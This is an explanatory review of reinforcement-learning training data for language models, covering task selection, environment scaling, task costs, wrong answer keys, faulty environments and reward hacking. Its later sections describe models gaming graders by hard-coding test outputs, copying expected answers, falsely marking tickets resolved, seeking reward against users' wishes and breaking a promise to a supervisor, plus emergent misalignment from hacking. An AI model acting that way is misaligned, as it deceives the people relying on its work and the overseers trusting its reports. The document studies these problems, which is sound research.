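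The most careful test of selection so far is *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 problems in mathematics, logic and science, with 12 random seeds for each method. Ordinary GRPO with uniform sampling raised the average over 12 benchmarks by 7.76 points. None of the eight methods for selecting or reweighting attempts clearly improved on that, with average differences from uniform sampling of −0.90 to +0.08 points.

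One of the eight was a stricter version of DAPO's filter that kept only groups with two or three passes out of five. It scored 0.08 points above uniform sampling, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.67 to +0.82. This isn't a full test of DAPO, because the discarded groups were not replaced, so the model trained on less data. The filter also saved no compute on generation, since it was applied after the model had made its attempts. Three methods that adjusted the mix of subjects during training scored 0.16 to 0.61 points above a fixed equal mix, but these differences could also be due to chance.

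As in instruction tuning, a smaller study could have identified the wrong method as best. The selection method that scored highest with three seeds scored below uniform sampling with twelve. In a related test of nine methods, leaving out the logic benchmarks and most of the science ones changed which methods ranked highest, and the rankings with and without those benchmarks had a weak negative correlation of −0.33.

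Other studies from 2026 do report gains from selection. *IRDS* (2026) reports leads of about 4 points on two Qwen models but only 0.5 on Llama 3.1 8B. *CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compares problems by how much they engage the parts of a Qwen model most involved in reasoning. Training on the problems that engaged those parts least beat training on random ones by 1.6 to 2.9 points on three benchmarks. Chen and colleagues had expected the opposite and conclude that the best problems depend on the training conditions.

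Adding new environments has a more consistent record. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of environments E, tasks T and attempts per task n separately. They define the loss as −log(success rate) and, leaving out an interaction term, fit

`L = L∞ + A·T^−0.26 + B·E^−0.41 + C·n^−0.11`

for an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and code. Ten times as many environments shrink their term to 39% of its size. The same increase in tasks shrinks theirs to 55%, and in attempts to 78%. The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject that they tested, though the exponents varied.

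The benefit of adding an environment depends on how much it differs from the existing ones. In the mathematics and code experiments, a new environment was often just a variant of the same Python tool, such as one that remembers earlier commands. Where He and colleagues could separate new worlds from variants, new worlds, such as unfamiliar software repositories or apps, had an exponent of 0.44. Structural variants of an existing world had an exponent of 0.28, about the same as new tasks, and changes to content alone had 0.07. Spreading a software model's 64 environments over eight repositories instead of one raised its success in unfamiliar repositories from 18.0% to 26.1%.

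When there were few environments, adding more tasks barely improved results. *Agent World Model* (2026) found that training on ten environments made a model much worse, probably through overfitting, while training on 100 brought large gains and training on 526 brought more. In *Agent-World* (2026), increasing the number of training environments from zero to 1,978 raised the average score across four areas of tool use from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after 500.

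Quality still matters within a varied collection. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that a collection of 2,575 tasks and 85 environments, with every environment checked by running it, gave better results on a tool-use test than much larger collections. But the collections also differed in other ways, and adding more environments to the EnvFactory collection still helped. He et al. also found that when half of the pool was synthetic, a generated environment was worth about 0.7 of a real one, and a generated task was worth a little over half of a real one. With more than about 3.4 generated tasks for each real one, the model did clearly worse than with the real tasks alone.

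### How much a task is worth

The case for expensive tasks rests on the cost of attempting them. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues, whose company Mechanize builds and sells environments, estimated the compute that one task would soon use in one training run:

`64 attempts × 500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $480`

If a lab uses the task five times, the total is $2,400. The token price is what xAI charged for Grok 4, and the token count is a forecast for the following year. With the 100,000 tokens that Mechanize was seeing at the time, five uses would cost $480. Erdil and colleagues argue that spending $100 on a task and $2,400 on running it makes little sense, and predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

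Suppose that 40% of $100 tasks and 80% of $1,000 tasks turn out to be useful (both shares are made up). If the lab also spends $2,400 on compute for each task, a useful task costs $6,250 in total when it buys the $100 tasks and $4,250 when it buys the $1,000 tasks. If compute is $240 per task, the totals are $850 and $1,550, so the $100 tasks are the better buy. The two options cost the same when compute is $800 per task, so the argument for buying expensive tasks depends heavily on the estimate of compute cost.

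The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks Mechanize's estimate is too high for the average environment, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, though he agrees that some environments will justify high spending. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (September 2025), he puts the cost of one attempt at a hard software task at $0.10 to $1, compared with Mechanize's $7.50. He also expects many tasks to need much shorter attempts. In the comments, he adds that labs may charge customers three times what the computing costs them, which alone would cut the $2,400 figure to $800.

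A lab can also avoid wasting compute on bad tasks by running a few trial attempts first. Eight attempts cost $60 at Mechanize's prices, and they are enough to flag a task that the model always passes or always fails. But the lab would also reject most tasks with a 2% pass rate, because the model would usually fail all eight attempts, and it would miss a task whose grader rewards the wrong behaviour.

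Barber and Denain heard that tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, which is below Mechanize's forecast. Prices of $20,000 are rare. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. He et al. generated tasks automatically for about $0.18 each and environments for about $4 each, but these were for models with at most 14 billion parameters and probably involved much simpler work.

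Greenblatt mainly argues against the claim that good environments will cause a jump in AI capabilities. He thinks better environments already drove a substantial part of the progress from late 2024 to September 2025, so the existing trend includes their benefit. In his view, many advances that look large from inside a company add up to steady progress, which would slow without them. He still expects better environments to drive much of this steady progress. He allows that labs may have neglected environments until recently, which would make a jump possible, but he sees little public evidence for this.

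Labs may struggle to get good tasks even if they are willing to pay for them. Mechanize argues in *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) that expertise is the scarce input, and that full-time specialists should replace contractors who produce simple tasks in bulk. One founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work is hard, but finding them is not especially hard. Another interviewee worried about contractors using language models to write their tasks. A lab researcher complained about hastily generated copies of websites with so many bugs that they were useless for training.

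## Wrong answer keys and faulty environments

A task of the right difficulty can still give wrong rewards if its answer key has a mistake or its software fails during an attempt. Research on these errors looks contradictory. One team reversed 40% of the rewards and accuracy fell by less than 4 points, another got large gains from random rewards, and a third found that wrong answer keys lowered accuracy by about 9 points. Much of the disagreement comes from treating different kinds of error as the same. In all three cases the errors were already in the rewards, which is a different problem from a model learning to exploit its grader.

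### Errors that strike at random

In the simplest case, the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an attempt is correct. Let s be the share of attempts that are correct, TPR (the true-positive rate) the chance that a correct attempt gets the reward, and FPR (the false-positive rate) the chance that a wrong one does. The expected reward is then

`E[r] = TPR · s + FPR · (1 − s) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · s`

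If a grader passes 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones, the expected reward is 0.2 + 0.7s, where s is the fraction of attempts that are correct. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the constant 0.2 has no effect. The model can still raise its expected reward only by getting more attempts right, but each improvement raises it by 70% as much as it would with a perfect grader. The 0.7 is the grader's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J.

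Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does to training over time. If b is the share of attempts that are wrong, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the reward, their simplest model of GRPO gives

`db/dt = −η · (J/σ) · b²(1 − b)²`

Wrong attempts die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, the model drifts. When J is positive, its size affects only how fast training goes. Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as many steps when J is 0.5.

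That estimate fits tasks the model solves about half the time, but their formula implies a much larger delay on hard ones. Suppose the grader is wrong a quarter of the time in each direction, so J is 0.5, and the model solves a task in 2% of attempts. Only about 6% of the rewards then go to correct attempts, and learning is roughly six times slower than with a perfect grader.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial grading errors. As predicted, accuracy on new tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But noise did lower the final score in these runs, which lasted only two epochs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grading errors, gives a final score of 20.8 without errors. With a J of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct code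 and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong code.

More training can't always close such a gap. If the objective includes a KL term, random errors multiply the useful part of the reward by J but don't weaken the KL term, so the model settles closer to where it started, however long it trains.

### Reversing 40% of the rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards on a random share of them, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. With 40% of problems reversed, the model's MATH500 score still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% under accurate rewards. Training collapsed when 50% of problems were reversed.

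Both results fit the formula, since reversing 40% of rewards leaves J at 0.2 and reversing 50% leaves it at 0. The result for Llama-3.1-8B fits less well. Gupta and Joshi note that it collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, when J was still 0.4 and learning should only have slowed.

Lv and colleagues think rewarding wrong answers can do little harm because the reasoning behind them is often worth reinforcing. To test this, they ignored the answers and gave a small reward for each phrase such as "First I need to". The score peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the model reasoned for so long that it ran out of room to answer. They conclude that RL mostly brings out reasoning learned in pretraining, and limit their claim about noisy rewards to models that already reason well.

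They reversed the grades for whole problems because they expected errors on individual attempts to matter little. A study by Plesner and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi review, found the opposite on coding tasks. Reversing the grades for up to 15% of whole groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual grades lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

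In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the correct answers altogether. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH500, with five kinds of reward.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing (half of all attempts, at random) | 21.4 points |
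| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

The random reward has a J of 0, so by the formula it should have taught the model nothing. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, which it did in 65% of its answers even though it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with every reward except the one based on correct answers, including the random one, made the model use code more often. With correct answers, code use rose at first but ended below its starting level. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training.

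Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards can strengthen a habit because of clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability, often to 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to its lower limit of 0.72 but can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1. For such a token, the limit restrains only decreases, so random updates tend to make common tokens more common. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, scores rose or fell by chance. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* makes clipping its main explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this and argues that clipping mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

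Memorization is a third possibility. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B completed only 3.8%. On a new benchmark that neither model could have memorized, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes particular layers that appear to switch the network from reasoning to recall.

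Shao and colleagues' results also point to something specific to Qwen. Random and wrong rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, every reward except the correct one changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that before anyone claims RL has improved a model's reasoning, the model should beat the score from putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training. These results don't show that RL can do without correct answers when a model has to learn something new.

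### When the wrong answers really are wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used as keys. These were the answers that the Qwen model gave most often and that a checker had judged not to match the original key. In a sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different format.

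To clean the full set, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and compared these answers with the "wrong" keys using a symbolic checker and a second model. They removed 16.4% of the set and kept 12,769 problems. A final check of 100 problems found no errors. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned set with GRPO, making 16 attempts per problem.

When every answer key was wrong, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH500 than one trained on correct keys, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, an easier competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from an average of 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 when all were.

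Answer keys made of random whole numbers did far more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score. Each problem had a fixed false answer that the model would rarely reach by reasoning, so the few rewards probably went to lucky guesses. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, rewards were random and did not depend on the model's answer.

Zhu and Kang go too far in calling the earlier claims of robustness invalid. The model trained entirely on wrong keys still beat the untrained one when each had a single attempt per problem. The losses are also similar in size. Lv and colleagues measured a loss of 3.8 points on MATH500 with 40% of rewards reversed, and Zhu and Kang measured a loss of a little over 3 with 50% of keys wrong. The cleaned data does refute the idea that the correctness of the keys hardly matters.

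Single-attempt scores also miss some of the harm. With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong keys scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model. Its answers to AIME questions shrank from 1,343 tokens to 932. It also received 149% more reward during training than the model trained on correct keys, because the wrong keys matched answers it already tended to give. Rewarding these existing mistakes reduced the pressure to explore alternatives.

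Large models' tolerance of junk web text is weak evidence that they will tolerate wrong answer keys. Junk text such as a cookie notice has almost no bearing on any question the model will face, whereas a wrong key rewards one specific false answer to a question and withholds the reward from the right one.

Suppose that 70% of attempts at the Python list problem are right, 10% wrongly use a set and 20% fail in other ways, and that the answer key contains the set-based output. No right answer earns a reward, but a third of the wrong ones do, so J for this task is −0.33. As training makes the set more common among the wrong answers, J falls towards −1. A dataset with 10% wrong keys may have an average J well above zero even though each of those tasks trains the model in the wrong direction.

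Fine-tuning on wrong solutions does less harm than RL with a wrong answer key, since most of the steps the model copies may be sound. RL with a wrong key rewards the attempts that reached the false answer, and those are more likely to contain the mistake that produces it.

### Human errors in database tasks

Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made by accident. The tasks came from BIRD, a dataset in which a model turns a question into a query in the database language SQL. The grader runs the model's query and a reference query and compares the results. One researcher reviewed a random sample of 600 tasks and corrected the errors, and a second checked each correction. Of the 600 tasks, 372 (62%) needed correcting.

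Training on the original data instead of the corrected version lowered the scores of five models, ranging from 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, by between 5.7 and 12.1 points on a separately corrected benchmark. This is the most useful result for builders, because the errors were real, the models came from several families, and the benefit came from repairing 600 tasks without adding any.

### Correcting for the errors

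If a grader's errors are random and their rates are known, the formula for expected reward also gives a correction:

`corrected reward = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)`

On average, the corrected value equals the true success rate. For the grader that passes 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones, a pass counts as 1.14 and a fail as −0.29. As J shrinks, the corrected values get larger in magnitude and vary more. Gupta and Joshi describe a second version that needs only the rate at which the grader rejects correct answers. It estimates that rate by having a small model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. With real graders, this version added 1.2 to 2.8 points.

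Zhu and Kang tried five changes to GRPO, including this correction and DAPO, with half the answer keys wrong. All five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys. On the database tasks, models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on data with the errors fixed, even though Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rate. The correction formula assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to earn a reward, but a wrong key rewards the same wrong answer every time.

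Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, try to repair wrong answer keys during training instead. They call a wrong key active if the model sometimes gives the key's false answer, and inactive if it never does. An inactive key wastes attempts, like a task that is too hard, while training on an active key makes the model more likely to give the false answer.

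Early in training, accuracy rises about as fast on problems with wrong keys as on the others, because skills learned from correct keys carry over. The method relies on this pattern. After about five epochs, it replaces each problem's key with the model's current most common answer if that answer's share of attempts has been rising and it has also been the most common answer so far. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 800 problems. The untrained model scored 24.8.

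| Wrong keys | Inactive | Inactive, repaired | Active | Active, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Repair helped in every row, though the gains are uneven enough to suggest that chance played a large part. When half the keys were wrong and active, more than 90% of the replacement answers were correct. In the same setting, a standard technique from image classification, which treats the examples with the lowest loss as reliable, did badly, scoring 18.1, because in RL a low loss often just means that every attempt passed or every attempt failed.

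The theory behind the repair assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one in the key. This assumption fails for the keys that Zhu and Kang studied, which were the model's own most common answers, so a vote among its attempts would tend to confirm them. These errors need an outside check, such as a person or a stronger model.

The rejection of correct answers is easier to fix. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, mostly answers in an unexpected format, notation or language. A small model that rechecked only the rejections added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Tests that accept some wrong code can do little harm. In one study, they raised the training reward by 8.37 points and changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points.

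### When the environment is at fault

In longer tasks, a software fault may cause the outcome even when the grader judges that outcome correctly. *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, a June 2026 guest post by Auriel W, who worked on RL for Google's Gemini models, describes several such faults.

One example is a simulated customer database used to train a sales agent. Under heavy load, a caching bug makes the database return records that are several minutes old. The agent acts sensibly on the old records, gets a low reward, and learns to avoid the correct procedure. It ends up sending routine emails and leaving the sales records alone.

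Suppose, for example, that the correct procedure works 90% of the time with current records and never with old ones, while the cautious emails earn a reward 60% of the time with either. If the bug affects 40% of attempts, the correct procedure works only 54% of the time, and training shifts the model towards the emails. Because the bug affects the two behaviours unequally, it can reverse which one looks better, which a random error with a positive J can't do.

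Auriel W also lists leftover state as a fault. If the environment doesn't reset fully, changes from one attempt carry over into the next, and the model gets a reward or a penalty for something it didn't do. Suppose the task is to add a customer and the previous attempt's record is still there. An agent may pass without doing anything, or do the job properly and fail because the customer already exists. Running the same attempt twice from a supposedly clean start would reveal the problem, but grading only the final answers might not.

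A third fault is an environment that returns a default value instead of an error when a request is slow. The model then learns that the action always succeeds and never learns to retry it.

A bug in an environment produces new bad examples for as long as training runs, whereas a faulty record in a fixed dataset remains a single bad example. As the model's behaviour changes, it can also encounter the bug more or less often. Auriel W advises builders to make the software stop with an error when something breaks and to discard that attempt before it affects the model. If more than 5% of attempts fail because of the environment, Auriel W recommends fixing the environment before blaming the model.

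The 5% figure is a rule of thumb from reading thousands of records of attempts, not the result of an experiment. Gupta and Joshi found audits of graders for agents but no training studies, so nobody has measured how much a given rate of environment failures harms training. Discarding failed attempts could also introduce bias. If the software crashes mostly during long attempts, the model will train mainly on short ones.

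## Training against rewards that can be exploited

A grader that makes random errors usually still gives the highest reward to honest work, so it mostly slows learning. When a grader can be exploited, the agent can earn more reward by doing something other than the intended task. Auriel W gives the example of a coding agent whose grader checks only whether the tests pass. The agent learns to write the expected outputs directly into the program, which then fails on the first real input. A customer support agent rewarded when a ticket changes from open to resolved learns to click "resolve" while the customer still has the problem.

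The people Barber and Denain interviewed said the most important quality of an environment is resistance to such exploits. One mentioned models that look up the fix in later versions of the software when a careless builder has left those versions in the repository.

### One exploit in a hundred attempts

Suppose a model working on the Python list problem tries an exploit in 1% of its attempts, such as copying the expected outputs from a file it can open, and the exploit always earns the reward. In the other 99%, the model works honestly and succeeds 20% of the time. Assume this success rate stays fixed because the model can't predict which honest attempts will succeed. In real training, honest work would usually improve too, so the exploit's share of attempts would grow more slowly.

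If the builder fine-tunes the model on all its attempts, it copies them in proportion and exploits stay at 1%. If the builder keeps only the rewarded attempts, then out of every 1,000 there are 10 exploits and 198 honest successes, so exploits make up 10/208, or 4.8%. The builder can now collect new attempts from the new model and repeat the process. Because an exploit is five times as likely to earn the reward as an honest attempt, each round multiplies the odds of an exploit by five:

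`odds after k rounds = 5^k / 99`

| Rounds | Exploits | Attempts that earn the reward | Attempts that really do the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 20.8% | 19.8% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 36.1% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 64.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 86.3% | 89.1% | 2.7% |

Someone watching only the reward would see excellent progress, even though the share of attempts that do the task had fallen to about a seventh of its starting value.

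RL does much the same thing in many small steps. If the training objective includes a KL term, the end point has an exact formula. The distribution that maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence is

`π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(expected reward of y / β)`

where π₀ is the starting model, y is a way of attempting the task, and β does the same job as the constant c in the RL objective given at the start. The formula uses the expected reward because the model can choose to work honestly but can't choose to succeed. An exploit has an expected reward of 1 and honest work has 0.2. With β at 0.1, the difference multiplies the odds of an exploit by exp(0.8/0.1), or about 2,981, and exploits end up at 97%.

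### How far each method can push

As in web filtering, keeping a share f of a pool moves the distribution by log(1/f) nats, or 4.6 for 1%. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, moves it by

`KL = log n − (n − 1)/n`

if there are no ties. That comes to 3.2 nats for the best of 64 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

Both methods limit how much more common a behaviour can become, and the builder sets that limit in advance. A filter that keeps a fraction f of attempts can make a behaviour at most 1/f times as common, and best-of-n can make it at most n times as common. In the worked example, the filter keeps the 20.8% of attempts that are rewarded, so one round can make exploits at most 4.8 times as common. Exploits reach that limit because the filter keeps all of them.

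With pass/fail rewards and a random choice among the passing samples, best-of-n selects an exploit here at most 4.8% of the time, however large n is. That share would be much higher if the exploit scored even slightly better than an honest success, perhaps because the grader gave a small bonus for speed. The best of 64 samples would then be an exploit whenever one appeared, which happens 47% of the time.

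Repeated updates have no such built-in cap. Each round has its own limit, but the next round samples from a model that has already changed, so the limits multiply. After four rounds, exploits are 86 times as common as at the start. An exploit with a starting rate of p can spread to every output with a KL divergence of only log(1/p) nats from the starting model. Here that is 4.6 nats, the same selection pressure as a filter that keeps 1% of web pages.

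An exploit that starts at a rate of 0.1% instead of 1% needs only about 1.4 more rounds to reach the same share of attempts, as long as it appears in them at all.

### Overoptimizing a learned reward

The best-known measurements of this problem are from before RLVR became common, when the usual grader was a reward model trained on human preferences. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more human judgments than they could afford, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy.

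The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted

`best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)`

`RL: R = d(a − b·log d)`

where R is the gain in gold score and a and b are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. The constant a describes the early gain and b the later loss. For best-of-n with made-up values of 1 and 0.25, the gold score peaks at 4 nats and is back where it started at 16.

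Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimization. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Optimizing a larger language model against the same proxy improved the gold score less, but the score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

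RL used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain and for the same harm. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how hard different methods optimise. KL measures how far a model has moved, including in directions unrelated to the reward, and even a small move can do harm. The nats in the previous comparison are best read as limits on what each method can do, not as a way to compare their risks.

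Random noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score fell, for the same reason as in the web-filter experiment. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

Later work supports the general shape more than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. The RL formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the logarithm in the RL formula isn't firmly established. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward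 optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the size of the preference dataset, which is probably what a builder would most like to know.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 era, which Gao and colleagues considered too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose. They cautioned that their laws might not hold for models that could.

### Planted rewards in a small model

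Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) studied how an exploit spreads by planting one. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote short texts for a reward of

`reward = (1 − w) · visible + w · hidden`

where the visible score measured the task in the prompt and the hidden score was 1 if the text contained a particular word. The prompt never mentioned the word. In one experiment the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, with a different hidden word in each training run.

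| Hidden word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

For words with a starting rate above about 1%, the results roughly match the worked example, and each doubling of that rate reduces the number of steps needed by only three to five. The rarer words took longer because the model first had to write them by chance. With 128 stories per step, "Tuesday" would have appeared about once every five steps at the beginning. By step 100 it was in 47.7% of the stories and still rising.

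An exploit can be rare enough to be harmless in a training run of finite length, so Prime Intellect's conclusion that no exploit is rare enough to be safe, and that rarity only delays hacking, is too strong. An exploit with a rate of one in a million would appear about once in 7,800 steps of this size, and most runs would end before it mattered. The company's own list of conditions for hacking includes a nonzero starting rate.

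Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, put the same condition into an equation. For any trait that an observer can recognise from the prompt and the output, one update changes its rate by

`change = Cov(ω, s)`

where s is 1 for outputs with the trait and 0 for the rest, and ω is the factor by which the update multiplies an output's probability. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In the first round of the worked example, ω is 4.8 for exploits and averages 0.96 for honest attempts, and the covariance is 3.8 percentage points, the rise from 1% to 4.8%. If no output has the trait, s is always 0 and so is the covariance. In practice a language model gives almost any output some tiny probability, so an exploit that never shows up gets no direct reinforcement but may still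 become likelier as the model learns similar behaviour.

Prime Intellect also varied the visible task while the hidden reward paid for the word "silver".

| Visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half the texts had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check at once | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the single easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
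| All checks, averaged | 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Seven checks, averaged | 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

When the model could make steady progress on the visible task, differences in the visible score supplied much of the training signal and the hidden word spread more slowly. If the visible task was too hard or already solved, only the hidden word still affected the reward. But the exploit reached half of the texts within 77 steps in every case, so moderate difficulty only delayed it. The differences in speed were also modest, and Prime Intellect tested one small model and reports no repeat runs.

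Two attempts to discourage the exploit had the opposite effect. A new rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains, made the visible task so hard that the model pursued hidden points at the expense of visible ones. Telling the model not to write about metals or metallic colours made the exploit take off at step 41 instead of step 64, perhaps because the instruction put metals into the context. In a 3-billion-parameter model the change was smaller, from step 66 to step 53.

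### From one exploit to other behaviour

Rewarding "Tuesday" also raised the frequency of "iron" by 20 percentage points and "river" by 10, apparently because the model switched to a different kind of story in which a day of the week could appear. Rewarding "copper" had almost no such effect, since a copper key fits easily into any forest story.

Soubki and colleagues use the term hitchhiking for traits that spread because they correlate with reward, even though the reward doesn't target them. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt included another person's suggested answer. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, and only correct answers earned a reward. Their equation closely tracked how the model's tendency to follow wrong suggestions changed during training. The grader had no flaw, but when suggestions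 are usually right, deferring to them correlates with reward, so training can strengthen the habit even where it leads to a wrong answer.

In a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about reward hacks, either in its prompt or through further training on synthetic documents, and then trained it with RL in coding environments from Anthropic's production runs. The model learned to hack the environments and also became misaligned in situations unrelated to those tasks, which is a more serious kind of spread. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated both versions with open models and environments and found some of the same misalignment. These results resemble those of the fine-tuning experiments with School of Reward Hacks, except that here the model produced the hacks itself. Because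 the researchers supplied the knowledge of the exploits, the experiments are better evidence of what can happen once a model hacks than of how often it would find a hack unaided.

A model may also learn to aim for reward in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, and OpenAI. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while another authority, such as the user, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

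`grader gap = rate₁ − rate₂`

where rate₁ is how often the first copy writes list comprehensions and rate₂ is how often the second does. A model that ignores its grader should have a gap near zero or below it. A gap of 50 points would mean that its style follows the grader's supposed taste a good deal of the time, against the wishes of the user.

They applied this to several stages of an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early stages to the late ones, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. The same held for honesty in one test, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on which behaviour it had learned that graders reward, but this mattered much less for the early version.

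To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a second model that hacked rewards less strongly. They also point out that a model can hack rewards without seeking reward. It can learn a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without representing a grader.

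It is unclear how general the trend is. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, compared Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. That was a course project on one family of models, and Olmo's RL training may have been too short or too clean to produce the effect. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. RL produced less hacking than the team expected, possibly because Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily after fine-tuning.

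A model may also form the habit of exploiting a reward before any exploit is visible. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) argues that RL on a flawed reward first teaches a model to predict which answers the grader will accept, whether or not they are correct. If so, an environment builder who only counts hacks would notice the problem late.

### Whether sound tasks dilute an exploit

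Adding clean text to a corpus usually makes a scattered error rarer in the model's output. Surrounding ten exploitable tasks with 990 sound ones may similarly make exploitation rarer, depending on whether the model can tell the two kinds apart.

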